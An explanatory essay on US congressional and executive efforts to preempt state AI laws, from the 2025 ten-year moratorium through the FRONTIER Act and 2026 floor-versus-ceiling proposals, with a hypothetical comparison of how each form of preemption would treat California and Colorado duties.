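In May 2024, before the task force finished its work, Thierer published a paper for the R Street Institute calling on Congress to adopt a learning-period moratorium. It would block new general-purpose AI regulators and licensing systems and preempt state and local AI rules. Since then, members of Congress have proposed pauses, ceilings and, most recently, a floor, and the president has tried to restrain the states without a statute. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

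### Two earlier pauses

Supporters of a learning period point to two precedents, and both bear out the task force's warning that pauses tend to become indefinite.

The first is the 1998 ban on internet access taxes, the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The study commission reported in April 2000, without the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations on the main tax questions. Congress extended the ban anyway, let it lapse in 2003, restored it a year later and eventually made it permanent, long after the study had ended. Still, a ban on a tax is unusually easy to extend, because customers save money and the main loser is a state treasury. If AI products hurt people during a pause, there would probably be more pressure to end it.

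The second precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing rules to protect the people aboard private spacecraft. The ban was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, and it is now due to end in January 2028. Because it restrained a federal regulator and not the states, it is evidence about how long pauses last but not about preemption. Unlike most of the AI proposals, it still let the agency act against a design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone, or had come close to doing so.

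### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into their budget bill. It barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included fairly simple statistical scoring tools. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, such as anti-discrimination law, and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

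IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes a late change that exempted state laws with criminal penalties. The committee that made the change wanted to protect enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the whole moratorium, but the House Rules Committee defeated her attempt.

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte supported the moratorium, which it describes as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Lieu and the other task force Democrats still in the House voted against the bill, but their votes are weak evidence of their views on AI because the bill also covered taxes and health spending.

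In the Senate, budget bills can pass by a simple majority, but their provisions must affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

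That vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption, though people often cite it as a rejection of the idea. Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The vote does show that hardly anyone would defend this version of preemption.

Republicans soon tried again. That September, the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner announced a bill for a five-year moratorium in *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025). In November, House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The Office of Congresswoman Matsui (2025) published a letter from members who strongly opposed this. Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

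### What the president can do without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, traces the order to Trump's statement a month earlier that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI.

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, and it cannot displace a state law by itself. The order therefore directs agencies to use powers they already have:

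- The attorney general must set up a group of lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify state laws it considers too burdensome, and agencies must look at whether they can withhold certain grants from states that have such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission must consider whether statutes they already enforce override state AI rules.
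- Two of the president's advisers must draft legislation for Congress.

Most of these powers are limited. The Commerce Department's list may help government lawyers choose whom to sue, but no company can cite it as a reason to ignore a state law. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that the FCC has said it could get involved in preempting state AI laws. The FCC would need a statute that gives it that power. It lost the Tennessee broadband case in 2016 because it had no such statute, and Congress wrote the communications statutes long before companies sold access to language models.

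The clearest result in court has come from Colorado, where the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit. The department could hardly have relied on preemption, because no federal AI statute conflicted with Colorado's. Colorado replaced its act before any ruling on the merits, so the administration probably got some of what it wanted through pressure. Repeating this against fifty states would be hard, since an argument against one state's discrimination rules may be useless against another's safety rules.

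The advisers' work led to a legislative framework in March 2026, in which the administration asked Congress to preempt state restrictions on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while lawmakers in states with leading AI laws objected. The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

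ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that, despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later. They had enacted slightly fewer AI laws by July than in 2025, but that could have many causes. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. He seems right, because most bills outside the budget process need 60 votes in the Senate.

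### Why Congress usually writes a replacement

The 2025 moratorium was also historically unusual. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined how Congress had dealt with earlier technologies and found that it does not typically preempt state law without replacing it with a federal rule.

In the 1960s, California limited car emissions, and carmakers asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967 but let California seek a waiver, so the industry had to meet two standards instead of fifty. When states began considering food labeling bills in the late 1980s, Congress wrote strict national rules, which states could enforce but not change. It also built federal expertise on drugs and nuclear safety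 that few states could match.

Vermont's law on genetically modified food is the closest precedent for one state setting rules for the whole country, as some fear California will do with AI. Vermont required labels on such food when no other state had a labeling requirement in force. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress acted because the law had serious flaws and other states seemed likely to copy it. In September 2025, they saw no AI law that met both conditions.

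The pattern has exceptions. The Internet Tax Freedom Act displaced state taxes without creating a federal one. In 1978, Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes while reducing federal regulation of them, although federal safety rules stayed in place.

The airline law also matters for a legal objection to moratoriums. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. A moratorium that only restricted states might fail that test. But the Court has accepted the airline law because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares. Congress could perhaps save a moratorium by writing it as a right to develop and sell AI, so the objection is probably more a drafting problem than a permanent barrier.

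Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, because developers sell the same model nationwide and federal agencies are better placed than states to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also caution those who expect preemption to reduce regulation that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

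In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that followed this pattern much more closely than the moratorium had. In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they praised the serious work behind state frontier laws but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". They also thought only a law written by both parties would survive a change of government.

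According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. They would also have to hire federally licensed private organizations to judge whether their precautions were good enough. State attorneys general could enforce these duties alongside the federal government, much as they enforce COPPA. In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

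The draft therefore combined a federal ceiling with the time limit of a learning-period moratorium. Trahan's office says the time limit would force Congress to stay engaged. If Congress did nothing, states could add stricter rules after three years, and the federal duties would then work as a floor. Congress might well extend the ban on stricter state rules instead, as it did with the ban on internet taxes. But states would still be better off than under the 2025 moratorium, because developers would have federal duties while the ban lasted.

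The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is overstated, because the draft would have preserved state laws on the deployment and use of AI, as well as general privacy, civil rights and product liability law. But the line between development and use was less clear than the sponsors suggested. Trahan's office lists a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video as partly preempted, although people would normally encounter those watermarks when using a finished product. Route Fifty reports that a speaker from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime".

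Former task force members disagreed about the draft. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, supported it along with Obernolte. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission's co-chairs included Lieu and Valerie Foushee, both former task force members. This suggests that Lieu opposed the draft, though the group's statement does not prove it. DLA Piper also lists Trahan as a former task force member, but she was not one of the 24.

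LawAI said that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The draft's six sponsors moved in that direction. On July 23, 2026, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill text in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws to protect minors, their rules for government use of AI, and most regulation of businesses that use AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a release carried by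 Capitol Releases.

A state might argue that duties already in force, such as those in California's SB 53, were not "new." But the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, and the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government a stronger power than anything in SB 53. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or release for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the Act for otherwise leaving the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer.

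The bill would also leave some developers with fewer duties than they have now. A company that has trained a frontier model and earns $600 million a year must publish a safety framework under SB 53, because its revenue exceeds $500 million. If it has spent $800 million on AI in the past three years, the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. But it would not need a safety framework or an audit, because those duties start at $1 billion of AI spending over three years. California could not fill the gap, so the bill would act as a ceiling for this company without setting a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

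Another problem, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, is that the preemption would apply immediately, while the market for independent verification would take years to set up. The sponsors also narrowed which state laws the July bill would displace but dropped the three-year limit, making the displacement permanent, so it is hard to say that the bill was better for states in every respect.

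### The move toward a floor

Trahan later changed her position and, on November 19, 2026, proposed revisions that would let states keep stronger standards. The federal duties in the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, would then become a floor. This would give up much of what Obernolte wanted, since his office had presented the bill as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state laws.

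The same day, two Democrats from the task force, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, joined Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in announcing a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents an outline that the members would still have to turn into statutory text, and the exact wording of a preemption clause matters a great deal.

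Senate negotiators had meanwhile worked on a ceiling with stricter federal duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would legally require AI companies to take care to prevent harm and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. People who want strong regulation might accept losing the state laws if they trusted federal officials to block unsafe models.

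In December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill for "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Under a federal floor, California could enforce such limits if they survived other legal challenges. But a developer would find it hard to slow its work only for California, a problem that supporters of a ceiling have been describing.

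### An illustration with two state duties

The comparison below is hypothetical, since neither state duty is in force. Suppose California had enacted SB 1047's requirement that developers write, publish and follow a safety plan that includes conditions for shutting a model down. Suppose Colorado still required landlords to assess tenant-scoring software for discrimination every year. For the ceiling and the floor, assume Congress requires developers to publish a simpler plan with no shutdown conditions and landlords to run one basic bias test a year.

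| Form of preemption | California's safety plan | Colorado's discrimination assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | California cannot enforce it for ten years, and no federal duty replaces it. | Colorado cannot enforce it for ten years, but general discrimination law still applies. |
| Ceiling | Developers publish only the simpler federal plan. | Landlords run only the basic bias test. |
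| Floor | Developers must meet the federal minimum and California's shutdown conditions. | Landlords must run the federal test and complete Colorado's fuller assessment. |
| Bar limited to model development | California cannot enforce it. | Colorado can enforce it, because the landlord is using a model and not developing one. |

The last row is less certain for the firm that sells the scoring software. The firm could argue that requiring it to describe its training data and bias testing regulated how it developed its model. Colorado could reply that it was regulating the information a landlord needs to use the product. A court would have had to decide between these arguments under the June draft.

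The FRONTIER Act's narrower clause would change some of these results, and it might displace California's mildest duties more clearly than its toughest one. California would lose the power to make developers publish their plans. But the clause covers only disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so California could argue that it does not preempt SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. A developer would answer that the ban obstructed a federal system in which the Secretary of Commerce decides when to suspend a model, and after *Geier* that argument would have a fair chance.

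Colorado could still require the landlord's assessment. It could probably also require the software firm to explain its bias testing, because that duty does not concern catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the state could require the firm to tell the attorney general about probable discrimination. The bill's section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not expressly limit them to catastrophes. If a court counted discrimination as a safety incident, Colorado could not require the report. Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned of this kind of problem, and Congress could fix it by limiting that language to catastrophic risk.
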